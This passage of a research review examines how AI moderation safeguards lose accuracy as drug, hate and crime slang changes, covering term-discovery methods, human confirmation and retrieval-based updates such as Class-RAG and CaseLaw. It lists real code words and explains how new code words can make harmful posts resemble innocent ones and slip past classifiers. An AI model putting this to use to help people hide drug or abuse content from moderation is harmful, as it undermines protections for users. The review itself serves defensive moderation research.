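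This result does not independently confirm the English result in Jin and colleagues' study, because the tweets come from the same dataset. The hate-speech test covered only 4 to 14 March 2015, and the examples that Ushio and Camacho-Collados highlight again concern *My Kitchen Rules*. A few of the show's contestants therefore influenced the main results of both studies.

The mix of cases also contributed, because the older training tweets contained a smaller share of hate speech than the more recent sets. When the researchers discarded tweets from the recent sets to match the shares, the average relative gain in accuracy from recent examples fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, and two of the ten models did slightly worse with recent examples. Part of the reduction may be due to the recent sets being smaller.

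All ten models had already been trained on general text written during or after March 2015, but not on recent tweets labelled as hateful or not. Text identifying Kat as a contestant wouldn't be enough for a model to predict that annotators would label an insult to her as sexist. To correct this kind of ageing, a safeguard needs new labelled examples as well as new vocabulary.

### Which causes the evidence isolates

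The changed mix is the explanation with the strongest evidence. Its effect can be calculated from GPT-4o's scores, and Ushio and Camacho-Collados reduced that effect by matching the shares of hate speech. But Jin and colleagues held the mix constant and still found large losses on two datasets, so the mix can't explain every decline.

Deleting the words associated with new topics came closest to isolating the effect of those topics, but this was done on only one unusual dataset. Only the sentence pairs isolate new words, and without a comparison using familiar synonyms, they can't show how much of the effect comes from the words being new.

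None of these experiments measures the effect of deliberate code words alone, the change most relevant to drug and extremist slang. A writer who replaces a drug's name with a new code word is still discussing the drug but trying to hide it. The cooking-show tweets were openly hostile, and the pandemic comments used words that everyone soon knew. The losses in these studies are therefore a poor guide to how fast a safeguard for drug slang would age.

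### Newer models and newer words

The models in these studies are old. GPT-4o is the newest with a stated training cutoff, and its data ends in October 2023. Most of the others are small classifiers that need labelled training examples. Current models may handle unfamiliar words better, but recent tests mostly measure whether they understand new words, not whether they recognise harmful ones.

In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words and expressions and estimated when each first appeared. They then asked 21 models to define words from before and after each model's cutoff, first from the word alone and then with one example sentence. The table gives the percentage of correct definitions for three models with 2026 cutoffs and the average for all 13 commercial models tested.

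| Model | Cutoff | Older words, alone | Newer words, alone | Older words, with a sentence | Newer words, with a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | 57.5 | 19.5 | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 40.8 | 11.2 | 62.2 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | 32.9 | 12.5 | 45.3 | 17.4 |
| Average of 13 commercial models | | 34.7 | 11.1 | 51.7 | 31.2 |

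Even the 2026 models could define few words from after their cutoffs. Knowledge was already limited before that date. The five models that Kim and colleagues tracked by year correctly defined only 13% to 30% of words from their cutoff year. Web search only partly closed the gap.

The models did much better when they only had to choose the word that fitted a blank in a sentence. Given four options, the commercial models were right 91.1% of the time for older words and 83.3% for newer ones. This task may be closer to what a safeguard has to do, because a safeguard can sometimes recognise a harmful post without having learned the new term in it, as Carpenter and colleagues' test with Pokémon names showed.

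Kim and colleagues included only new forms, which leaves out existing words used as code, such as "snow" for cocaine. The models did worse on colloquial words, half of which were blends or abbreviations, than on institutional terms, so an average over all new words may overstate how well models handle slang. The newest models were also tested on only a few months of later words, so their individual scores are less certain.

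Tests of coded language come closer to a safeguard's task but don't measure ageing. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) compared how well models found coded language in Chinese online reviews. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest F1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms. Firoozfar and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4 and other recent models don't measure ageing either. To measure it in current models, researchers would need dated posts about drugs, extremism or fraud from before and after a model's cutoff, with the topic and the share of harmful posts held constant.

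## Finding new terms and confirming what they mean

An operator can't add a new term to a safeguard until somebody has found it and confirmed what it means. The work has five steps: collecting recent text, proposing candidate terms, inferring their meanings, having people confirm those meanings, and recording when, where and how people use the terms. Software can do much of the first three, but people have to deal with its mistakes.

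A search can find only the terms that appear in the text it covers. In *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, Zhu and colleagues used 1.27 million posts from 46 Reddit forums connected with drugs and online drug markets. About 44% of the posts came from a forum about Bitcoin, where drugs are a side topic. Reddit banned several of the other forums in early 2018, so anyone repeating the search today would need different sources.

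Researchers also tend to find unfamiliar communities by searching for familiar words. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (Okatsu, Takada and colleagues, 2026) used messages from 55 servers on Discord, a chat platform. Earlier researchers had found these servers by searching for 196 keywords, such as "drug" and "scam", and would have missed any server that avoided all of them.

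### Searching near known words

One way to find candidate terms is to look for words whose embeddings are close to those of known terms, as Simpson and colleagues did for marijuana. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, used this method to extend a hate-speech lexicon. They merged six published lists and cut them down to 749 seed words, the known terms from which a search starts. They took every word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to a seed and labelled these candidates by hand, rejecting 36% as harmless or irrelevant.

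Yuan and colleagues found "popcorn" used as a name for marijuana on Silk Road, as in this invented sentence: "The popcorn from this vendor smoked smoothly and got me high." A program that gives each word one embedding combines the words around "popcorn" in this sentence with those around it everywhere else in the collection. If most of those sentences are about drugs, "popcorn" ends up near "weed" and becomes a candidate. The search misses it if most are about cinemas, because it stays near "snacks".

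Ali and colleagues tried three embedding models, and the best expanded the list from 749 words to 1,433. They report that the longer list raised a classifier's accuracy from 0.79 to 0.85. The size of this gain is doubtful. For the original list, the paper gives recall of 0.74 for hateful posts and 0.62 for normal ones, and overall accuracy must fall between the two, so it can't have been 0.79. The classifier's training and test tweets also came from the same collection, so the result doesn't show that the longer list works better on later posts.

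### Hiding a known word

Zhu and colleagues instead looked for words that could replace a known drug name. Their program takes a sentence such as "The marijuana from this vendor smoked smoothly and got me high" and hides "marijuana". A version of BERT further trained on the Reddit posts then estimates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to fill the blank. If people often use "popcorn" in similar sentences, it should get a relatively high probability.

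Some sentences provide little information. In "Why is it so hard to find ___?", the missing word could be a drug, but it could also be "jobs" or "gold". The program therefore keeps a sentence only if at least one known drug name is among BERT's five most likely words for the blank. It then adds up each candidate's probabilities over the sentences it kept:

*w*(*c*) = Σ *h*(*c*, *m*)

Here *h*(*c*, *m*) is the probability of candidate *c* in sentence *m*. If "popcorn" had probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 in two sentences and zero in the rest, its total would be 0.03. The program ranks the candidates by these totals.

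Hiding the known name helps with words that also have an everyday meaning. The program scores "popcorn" only on how well it fits sentences about drugs, so thousands of sentences about cinemas do not lower its score. The table shows how many candidates were on a reference list, which for drugs was the DEA's.

| Search | Drugs, top 10 | Drugs, top 100 | Weapons, top 10 | Weapons, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
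| Neighbours of known words | 1 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| Hidden word, all sentences | 3 | 26 | 3 | 15 |
| Hidden word, informative sentences only | 5 | 36 | 4 | 20 |

The drug figures somewhat understate how many candidates were useful, because the DEA's list is incomplete. Zhu and colleagues examined ten candidates that were not on the list and considered only five to be real errors. The other five included drug names such as "md" and "mushrooms", but apparently also "alcohol" and "cigarettes", which they accepted because people mentioned them together with illegal drugs. They could not measure recall because they didn't know which of the DEA's terms these posts used to mean drugs.

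### Judging the rest of the sentence

Song and colleagues' drug classifier, JEDIS, hides the word in question and uses the rest of the sentence to estimate the probability that it refers to a drug. For example, it can assess "popcorn" in "The popcorn from this vendor smoked smoothly and got me high" without earlier examples of the word.

Hiding the word is necessary because Song and colleagues labelled the training examples automatically from a list of only 46 drug names. A model that could see the words could get every example right by memorising the list, but it would then fail on names that weren't on it. With the word hidden, the model has to learn how people write about drugs, which often stays the same when the names change.

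Context isn't always enough. "Oh boy do I love ___" could end with "ketamine" or "Fridays". The final score therefore gives some weight to the component that sees the word:

*p* = *α* × *p*(context) + (1 − *α*) × *p*(word)

Song and colleagues kept *α* between 0.90 and 0.99 because lower values made the system rely too much on the known names and miss others. The table compares JEDIS with other methods on 1,000 Reddit sentences and 1,000 from Silk Road's forum. None of the sentences contained any of the 46 names, so the methods had to find other drug words.

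| Method | Precision, Reddit | Recall, Reddit | F1, Reddit | F1, Silk Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of known words | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Cantreader | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Zhu and colleagues' list | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| JEDIS, context only | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| JEDIS, both components | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

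The context alone accounts for almost all of JEDIS's performance. The lists are usually right about the words they contain but miss most drug mentions. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found more drug words than JEDIS but raised many more false alarms. The test sentences came from the same forums and years as the training text, so the scores measure how well JEDIS finds unlisted words but not how well it finds words coined later.

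JEDIS judges words one sentence at a time, but people who maintain a lexicon need a list of candidates to review. Song and colleagues ranked the candidates by multiplying the number of times JEDIS flagged a word by the square of the share of its appearances that were flagged. In a hypothetical example, a word flagged in all 80 of its appearances would score 80, while one flagged in 200 of 400 would score 50. This puts unambiguous drug words first, so a common word that only occasionally refers to a drug may be too far down the list for anyone to review.

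### Where the searches fail

Rare words are hard to find by comparing embeddings. Training adjusts a word's embedding each time the word appears, so after a few appearances the embedding is still unreliable. Simpson and colleagues excluded such words, but doing so misses the newest slang. Including them can bring in misspellings. Song and colleagues found that Cantreader's candidates included "comfused" and "niceeeeee", because it favours words that are unusual outside the forum. Zhu and colleagues could not reproduce Cantreader's published results, even after contacting its developers.

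The method of hiding a known name is limited in a different way, because it can propose only words in BERT's fixed vocabulary. It cannot suggest "Valium" or "oxy", which are not in that vocabulary. BERT splits "meth" into "met" and "h", so the program wrongly proposed "met" as a drug name.

The choice of seed words also affects the results. One of the published lists included "India" as a slur, but Ali and colleagues removed it from their seeds because it would have led the search to the names of other countries. When Song and colleagues trained JEDIS with only 23 of its 46 drug names, its recall on Reddit fell from 0.62 to 0.34. Adding 18 terms that JEDIS had itself found raised F1 only from 0.64 to 0.65. A short seed list can therefore cause a system to miss many terms, but extending a reasonably good one brings little improvement.

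Methods that work for drug slang may not work for extremist language. In a preliminary test on hate speech, Zhu and colleagues' program produced many false matches for racial slurs. The researchers suggest this happened because people used the slurs loosely and interchangeably with swear words, whereas a drug name usually refers to one drug.

Similarity to seed words also performed poorly on a wider range of coded language. It correctly classified 51.5% of Firoozfar and colleagues' English posts as coded or uncoded, whereas labelling every post uncoded would have been correct for 55.2%.

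### Working out what a candidate means

Finding a suspicious word doesn't reveal its meaning. Seyler, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Dark Jargon Interpretation in Underground Forums*, tried to match each word on crime forums to an ordinary word that people use in similar contexts on Reddit. For each word, they counted the words within ten places of it and converted the counts into a probability distribution. They then compared the distribution *P* for the forum word with the distribution *Q* for each possible match:

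KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) × ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The program chooses the word with the lowest value. It matched "rat" to "malware" and "blueberry" to "kush", a type of marijuana. But it often found only the right kind of thing, not the exact meaning, as when it matched "shrooms" to "LSD" and "klonopin", a sedative, to "xanax", another sedative. Seyler and colleagues confirmed the meanings using a slang dictionary and web searches, but they published only a selection of matches and no overall success rate.

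Zhu and colleagues tested their program on a similar task, identifying which of 33 drugs a slang term meant. The program collected sentences containing the term, discarded those that did not seem to be about drugs, and predicted which drug name belonged in the term's place in each of the rest. It then chose the drug it had predicted most often. This answer was correct for 20% of the terms, compared with 3% for random guessing, and the right drug was among the top three for 38%. That is far too unreliable for a lexicon that has to name the drug, although a safeguard that blocks all illegal drugs might only need the general category.

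### Language models as interpreters

Language models can explain a term in words instead of choosing from a list. Fillies and Paschke (2024), in *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, tested GPT-4 on 69 altered terms, most of them words or emoji from TikTok that Steen and colleagues had collected in June 2022. GPT-4 correctly explained 79.4% without seeing the terms in use. When Fillies and Paschke added an example sentence for each of the 14 terms it had missed, GPT-4 got 13 right, raising the total to 98.5%.

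GPT-4 decoded all 17 unfamiliar respellings, such as "auti$m", but only about 60% of the emoji. The test was easier than interpreting a newly discovered term because each prompt stated what kind of alteration to expect, and the researchers had refined the prompts on the same terms. GPT-4 may also have learned the terms' meanings in training, since they were well established and news outlets had written about some of them.

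Newer models still have trouble finding the coded expressions in posts. GPT-5.4 found 62% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 66% when the prompt included Firoozfar and colleagues' descriptions of coding methods. About 70% of the expressions each model marked were correct.

Okatsu and colleagues studied much harder material. One of them chose 100 Discord messages about cybercrime that seemed difficult to understand. Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, lacked the relevant meaning of at least one term in 73 of them. Three graduate students wrote down what they thought each message meant, first from the message alone, then with the 20 messages before and after it, and finally with access to the channel's whole history, web searches, dictionaries and a language model. They then agreed on a reference interpretation, which a security expert reviewed. Three other students judged how many of the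 original interpretations matched it.

| Interpreter | Matches, message alone | Matches, with 40 nearby messages | Matches, with full history and outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, on average | 2.7 | 5.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 58 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33 | 41 | not tested |

Nearby messages helped the larger model much more than the students. The students could often tell that a conversation was about crime but did not know what a particular term meant. The models had probably been trained on some of the terms and could use the conversation to choose between meanings. The students mainly lacked outside knowledge and the earlier conversation, which they received only in the last stage.

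The students' final score is probably too high, because the same students wrote the reference interpretations. But they worked in Japanese on chats that contained English slang, so members of the Discord communities would presumably have done much better. The messages were unusually difficult, so the scores don't measure how often people or models misunderstand crime chats in general. Both models were open-weight because Okatsu and colleagues wanted to run them on their own computers rather than send sensitive messages to an outside company. More capable commercial models might score higher, but an operator with the same concern couldn't use them.

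### Plausible but wrong meanings

A model may produce a convincing but wrong explanation of an unfamiliar term. In the Discord study, a user asked how many "djs" were left, referring to David Jones, an Australian department store, but the model explained the term as related to discounts. The model also interpreted a phrase about pizza literally when it was code for child sexual abuse material. Reading coded phrases literally is a particularly serious mistake for a safeguard because it makes the message look harmless.

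In the final stage, the students' confidence averaged 78.5 out of 100 for interpretations that matched the reference and 75.8 for those that did not, so it was a poor guide to whether they were right. A reviewer who accepted only the confident interpretations would therefore have removed few of the errors.

A model can explain slang in more detail when it is given an example of the slang in use. In Security Boulevard's *Chinese Money Laundering Jargon via Google’s Gemini* (2026), Gary Warner describes asking Gemini about Chinese money-laundering terms and getting no useful answers until he pasted in an advertisement from a Telegram group. Gemini then explained dozens of terms, including "car" for a team that moves stolen money. Warner reprints these explanations without checking them against another source, so the post doesn't show how many were correct.

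### Asking a model to generate terms

A model can also propose terms without searching any posts. In *Using GPT-3 to Build a Lexicon of Drugs of Abuse Synonyms*, Carpenter and Altman (2023) gave GPT-3 a numbered list headed "ways to say" followed by a drug's name, with three known synonyms filled in, and had it continue the list. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each drug with different combinations of synonyms, then checked every term for two drugs by hand.

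| | Alprazolam (Xanax) | Fentanyl |
|---|---|---|
| Different terms generated | 1,019 | 1,428 |
| Real synonyms | 269 (26%) | 314 (22%) |
| Precision after automatic filters | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Real synonyms kept by the filters | 86% | 79% |

Of the 269 real terms for alprazolam, 221 were missing from the lexicon that had supplied the examples. The checkers counted a term as real if they could find one person online using it for the drug. They included brand names, misspellings and words in other languages, so not all of these terms were slang. Many of the wrong answers were names of other drugs, such as the antidepressant Zoloft.

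The automatic filters removed the names of other drugs and any term that web searches did not link to the right drug. The second filter would also reject a plausible new word that nobody had yet used online. This is sensible for a lexicon of current slang, but it prevents the method from anticipating future terms. Carpenter and Altman note that GPT-3's training ended in 2019, so its suggestions were several years out of date.

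### Who confirms the terms

Confirming a term takes knowledge of the subject. Carpenter and Altman's checkers, who had experience in drug research, searched the web and drug forums for each term and compared it with existing slang lists. Song and colleagues recruited two specialists from a company that monitors criminal activity online. After a trial on 100 sentences from each forum, they wrote rules for difficult cases. For example, "bars" counts as a drug word in "The bars can get you pretty high" but not in "Xanax bars", where it describes the shape of the pill.

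The specialists' agreement on the drug words was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for Reddit and 0.87 for Silk Road. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when harmful words are rare. If two people each marked a random 10% of words as drug terms, they would agree on 82% of the words (0.9² + 0.1²). To reach a kappa of 0.86, they would have to agree on about 97%.

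By comparison, the two people who labelled tweets for Carpenter and colleagues had a kappa of 0.56. They judged whether whole tweets were about opioids, with no definite rules for how closely related a tweet had to be. Clear rules probably explain part of the difference, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

Even careful reviewers can misjudge the slang of a community they don't belong to. Ali and colleagues count "sigma" as a new toxic term because of the post "typical sigma behavior", but the word can also be a compliment or a joke. They also treat "salads" as a hate word because someone used it as an insult in one post. Adding either word to a lexicon without noting its other uses would cause many false alarms. Okatsu and colleagues recommend involving native speakers and experts who know the communities.

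### The time and distress involved

None of these studies reports a review time per term, but the number of candidates gives a rough idea of the work. Carpenter and Altman's filters would have cut the 1,428 fentanyl terms to about 440, but would also have removed about 65 real ones. If each check took three minutes (an invented figure), one person would need about 71 hours for the full list and 22 hours for the filtered one. A second reviewer would double the total hours. Reading individual posts takes far more effort. In Carpenter and colleagues' study, one author labelled about 14,000 tweets.

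The work can also harm the people who do it. Zhu and colleagues cite 2019 reports by The Verge that content moderation had caused post-traumatic stress disorder in some cases, but they did not test whether their program would help professional moderators. Okatsu and colleagues trained their annotators in handling the data and let them take breaks or stop if they felt distressed, but did not measure whether these precautions worked.

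Limiting how much harmful material people read can make it harder for them to work out what a term means. The students in the Discord study understood most of the messages only when they could read the channel's full history, which meant reading more harmful material. An operator could use software to select the relevant parts of a conversation, but it might leave out the message that explained the term.

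### What to record

The final step is to record what the reviewers learned in enough detail for others to use it. The table shows what an entry for "bars" might contain. The place, dates and number of reviewers are invented.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Hidden meaning | Alprazolam pills |
| Example | "The bars can get you pretty high" |
| Innocent senses | Metal rods, places that serve drinks, prohibits |
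| Where people use it | A public drug forum, in English |
| Earliest and latest use found | 4 May 2014 and 9 November 2026 |
| Date confirmed | 20 November 2026 |
| Reviewers | Two, who agreed |

The entry needs separate dates for use and confirmation because reviewers may discover a term years after it appeared, as the DEA did with "moon rocks". The date of latest use helps maintainers decide when to check whether the hidden meaning is still in use. For "bars", that date has to come from a post that uses the word for the drug.

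Where a term is used matters because it may have its hidden meaning in only one community. "Djs" usually means people who play music, so a safeguard that treated it as a department store everywhere would often be wrong. A term's innocent meanings determine whether a safeguard can act on the word alone or has to check the rest of the message.

Some terms will remain unexplained. Even with the full history and outside sources, the students could not work out what "rw" meant in "Lemme google rw". Maintainers can keep such terms on a separate list, with the messages they appeared in, so reviewers can return to them if new evidence turns up.

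## Updating by retrieval

Once reviewers have confirmed what a term means, an operator can add it to a store that the safeguard searches for each decision. The store may contain labelled messages, past moderation decisions or definitions. Adding an entry does not change the model's weights, so it cannot cause forgetting, and the operator can undo it by deleting the entry. But the entry helps only if the system retrieves it when it is relevant and interprets it correctly.

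### Class-RAG's labelled examples

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that Meta developed to check prompts to generative AI systems. Its library contains prompts labelled safe or unsafe, each with its embedding and a short explanation of the label written by a language model.

Suppose an operator adds "The popcorn from this vendor smoked smoothly and got me high" as an unsafe example, and a user later writes "Which vendor has popcorn that smokes well?" Class-RAG would process the new message in four steps:

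1. An embedding model, or encoder, converts the message into an embedding.
2. A search program compares this with the embeddings in the library and fetches the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. If the encoder places the two popcorn sentences close together, the operator's new entry will be among them.
3. The system puts the message and the four examples, with their labels and explanations, into one prompt.
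4. A small version of Llama 3, fine-tuned for this task, reads the prompt and estimates the probability that the message is unsafe.

The classifier always receives both safe and unsafe examples, so it has to determine which kind the message resembles more. A safe example about making popcorn at home could help it avoid blocking recipes.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a change to the library takes effect within minutes to hours, depending on how fast the search index updates, while retraining a model typically takes several days to weeks. Their experiments did not time either process. The estimates also leave out the time needed to find and confirm a term, which is the same for both methods.

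### What the Class-RAG tests measured

Chen and colleagues trained the classifier on CoPro, a collection of prompts, and filled the library with 7,050 examples from it. They then tested the system on I2P++, an unfamiliar dataset that combines unsafe prompts for image generators with harmless photo captions. With only the CoPro examples in the library, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.229. Adding 1,691 new examples raised it to 0.791 without retraining.

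They also altered the test prompts in eight ways, such as changing capitals, joining words and adding typing errors. The table gives the average score over the original and altered prompts for each number of added examples.

| Examples added to the library | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 |

The last average in one of the paper's tables is misprinted as 0.912; the rows above it average 0.677. The first 212 examples produced 60% of the improvement, so even a small update can help considerably. The fully updated system still had difficulty with some alterations, scoring only 0.318 when the researchers inserted punctuation inside words.

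The new examples were unusually well suited to the test because they came from I2P++ and a second dataset, both of which the researchers also used for testing, though with different prompts. All the safe prompts in I2P++ were photo captions, so the new examples may have helped partly by letting the classifier tell captions from other prompts, which is easier than recognising harm.

None of the tests used new slang, and the procedure for choosing examples would be a poor way to collect it. Chen and colleagues grouped similar prompts, kept a central example from each group and discarded any group with only one member. An operator who did the same would discard a code word that had appeared in only one message.

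Fetching the nearest examples isn't always the best choice. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared three ways of choosing past decisions to show a model that was moderating posts on Bluesky. On a random sample of posts, the most typical examples of each violation worked better than random examples or the nearest ones. This result may not apply to slang, because typical examples are unlikely to contain a new code word. *CARO* (2026) objects more generally that Class-RAG can reason only by analogy with what is already in its library.

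### When the library's labels are wrong

Chen and colleagues tested how closely the classifier followed its examples by reversing every label in the CoPro library, removing the explanations and rerunning the CoPro test. The verdict changed from safe to unsafe for 8,142 of 8,184 safe prompts (99.5%), but from unsafe to safe for only 1,115 of 9,076 unsafe prompts (12.3%). They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which had already taught it to treat much of this content as harmful.

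A mistaken unsafe entry could therefore block innocent messages that resemble it. For example, an operator might add "typical sigma behavior" as a toxic post, as Ali and colleagues' lexicon would suggest. The system would then fetch that entry whenever someone used "sigma" as a compliment. The experiment doesn't show how often one bad entry would change a verdict, because the researchers reversed all the labels at once. With a single bad entry, the other three examples would usually still be correct.

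The experiment also suggests that it is hard to make the classifier stop blocking a word that has become harmless. If the targets of a slur reclaim it, an operator can delete the unsafe entries and add safe ones, but the classifier may keep blocking the word because of what it learned in training. The operator would then have to retrain the classifier, causing the delay that retrieval was meant to avoid. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system struggles to follow safe examples and say they plan to work on this.

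### CaseLaw's vote among past decisions

CaseLaw, the system described in *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by using the examples themselves to determine the verdict. It comes from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company that runs the RedNote social network. Its library holds 40,000 posts labelled by human moderators. A model called NoteCap first condenses a new post into a structured summary that includes the post's topic, main claim and six to eight suspicious passages, quoted verbatim. An encoder converts the summary into an embedding, and the system fetches the 16 most similar cases.

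Each case has its own similarity threshold and votes for its label only if its similarity to the new post meets that threshold. For example, if a high-risk case has a threshold of 0.85, a safe case has a threshold of 0.70, and the new post has a similarity of 0.80 to both (invented figures), only the safe case votes. The label with the most votes wins, and ties go to the label whose voting cases are more similar to the post on average. If none of the 16 cases qualifies, the system sends the post to a human reviewer.

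Lu and colleagues set each threshold by testing how different values affected missed violations and false alarms. Cases that only hint at something harmful got higher thresholds, so they would vote only on very similar posts. A code word is this kind of hint. A strict threshold would prevent many false alarms, but it could stop a case from matching a post that used the same code word in a different sentence.

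To test how the system adapts to a new policy, the researchers collected 50,000 RedNote posts about antagonism between men and women and sorted them into four levels of risk. They then added exemptions, such as one for factual posts about an individual that don't generalise to a whole gender. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. CaseLaw's operators updated the labels of the affected library cases but did not change its models. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the four levels.

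| System | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6%, 83.9% | 82.9%, 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5%, 78.6% | 66.0%, 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2%, 76.6% | 65.1%, 65.6% |
| Model with a fixed set of examples | 64.9%, 64.9% | 54.1%, 53.8% |

CaseLaw lost less than two percentage points, while the others lost between 11 and 14. The comparison may be unfair to the fine-tuned model, because Lu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained it on the new labels. That model declined about as much as the one whose examples they deliberately left unchanged. The test therefore shows that an operator can update CaseLaw through its library, but not that this works better than retraining.

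Class-RAG's decline is consistent with the reversed-label experiment. All the exemptions lowered a post's risk level, and in that experiment Class-RAG tended not to reclassify content as safe when its examples changed. Lu and colleagues do not say whether they also updated Class-RAG's library, so this explanation is uncertain.

CaseLaw also performed well on comments from the incel forum r/Braincels, with 87.9% precision and 90.3% recall. Lu and colleagues don't report splitting these comments by date, so the result doesn't show how well an older library would handle newer incel slang.

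### Why new slang is harder than a new policy

CaseLaw rests on the premise that the meaning of content stays fairly stable while policies change. This was true in the test, where the posts stayed the same and only their labels changed. The premise fails for new slang, such as "popcorn" for marijuana, because the word's meaning changes while the drug policy stays the same.

NoteCap and the encoder are frozen, so they may not reflect a word's new meaning. NoteCap could summarise an advertisement for "popcorn" as a snack recommendation, and the system would fetch cases about snacks. If these met their thresholds, they would vote the post safe and no human reviewer would see it. Human review catches posts that resemble nothing in the library, so it can miss a post when a good code word makes it resemble something innocent. Keeping passages in their original words offers some protection if NoteCap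 selects the passage containing the code word.

A new term also starts with few cases in the library, and older cases may outvote them. An operator could add many similar examples of the term, but a repetitive library works less well. When near-duplicates made up three quarters of the 40,000 cases, CaseLaw's average F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. Those duplicates replaced more varied cases, so adding a few dozen examples to a full library should do much less harm. Imbalance between labels had a similar effect, with an average F1 of 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest.

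### Looking up definitions

A single definition can cover many sentences for which an operator would otherwise need separate examples. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of how slang spreads on Reddit, includes a simple prompt that uses definitions. A language model receives a community's glossary, a message and the surrounding conversation, and has to list the glossary terms that the message uses in their slang sense. If the glossary defines "bars" as alprazolam pills, the model should list "bars" for "The bars can get you pretty high" but not for "The bars close at two".

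Putting the whole glossary in every prompt becomes expensive as the glossary grows. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) instead searches each text for listed terms and gives the model only the matching definitions. Its glossaries of derogatory terms, built from Wiktionary, have 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. For each match, a language model decides whether the text uses the term in its derogatory sense. A second check, without the glossary, looks for attacks on people because of their identity. The system flags the text if either check finds hate speech.

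The table compares the second check alone with the full system on 1,600 tweets. The smaller models were versions of Llama with eight billion parameters.

| Language and model | F1 without glossary | F1 with glossary |
|---|---|---|
| English, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| English, smaller model | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| French, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| French, smaller model | 0.67 | 0.81 |
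| Greek, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Greek, smaller model | 0.80 | 0.84 |

With Claude, the English glossary raised recall from 0.76 to 0.89 and lowered precision by only one point. The glossary check alone had a recall of 0.29, because most hateful tweets contained no listed term that it flagged as derogatory. A glossary therefore works better as an addition to a general check than as a filter for selecting which texts reach the model.

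Liartis and colleagues argue that the glossary is most useful for rare and emerging terms, which ordinary test sets seldom contain. This is plausible, but their test didn't measure it. The system matches dictionary forms of words, so it can recognise a plural but would probably miss a deliberate respelling. Descriptions of coding methods, like those of Firoozfar and colleagues, should need updating less often than a glossary, but they can't supply the meaning of a new code word.

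### Searching the web

A system that looks up unfamiliar terms with a live search does not need a maintained glossary. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to do this for Chinese. Their system, SeTox, picks out a suspicious expression, searches Google for it and uses the results to judge the sentence. One example is "spring mountain philosophy", which became a term for scheming people after a television gala in February 2024. The model's training data ended in October 2023, and without search it invented a harmless meaning for the phrase.

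The table gives the share of 490 toxic sentences that each system detected. The last column covers terms that the original Qwen model could not explain.

| System | All terms | Terms unknown to Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 62.1% | 52.4% |
| Trained, without search | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| Trained, with search (SeTox) | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview, without search | 91.8% | 91.5% |

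Training accounted for about four fifths of the improvement, even on unknown terms. It apparently taught the model to treat odd expressions in general as suspect. But without search, the trained model often gave the wrong reason for a correct verdict. For example, it interpreted a phrase that sounds like "mentally ill" in Chinese as meaning that someone was emotionally detached. An operator who shows explanations to users or reviewers would need search for that reason alone.

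SeTox wrongly flagged only about two of 134 harmless sentences, according to a calculation from its published scores. Gemini, a newer and larger model, detected almost as many toxic sentences without searching, probably because many of the terms were in its training data. Gemini would lose that advantage on terms coined after its training cutoff.

The test also favoured search. Cui and colleagues included a term only if Google's first page of results showed its toxic meaning, and SeTox used the same search engine. If dealers adopted a word last week, the results may not show that meaning yet. Language models also wrote the example sentences, and were instructed to express the toxic meaning only through the chosen term. In Kim and colleagues' study of new Korean words, which had no comparable requirement, search only partly closed the gap between old and new words.

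A search can fail if the system looks up the wrong words. SeTox's query included the whole toxic term in 91% of cases and matched it exactly in 75%. In one failure, the system split a sentence in the wrong place and searched for a meaningless fragment instead of a swear word.

### An encoder that does not know the word

An out-of-date encoder can retrieve the wrong entries even when the store is current. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) calls this temporal drift. The encoder's training fixes its associations between words, while the documents and queries it handles keep changing. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?*, give the example of "Willow", the name of a Taylor Swift song and later of a Google quantum computing chip. An encoder that learned the word from texts about the song may retrieve documents about the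 song when the question is about the chip.

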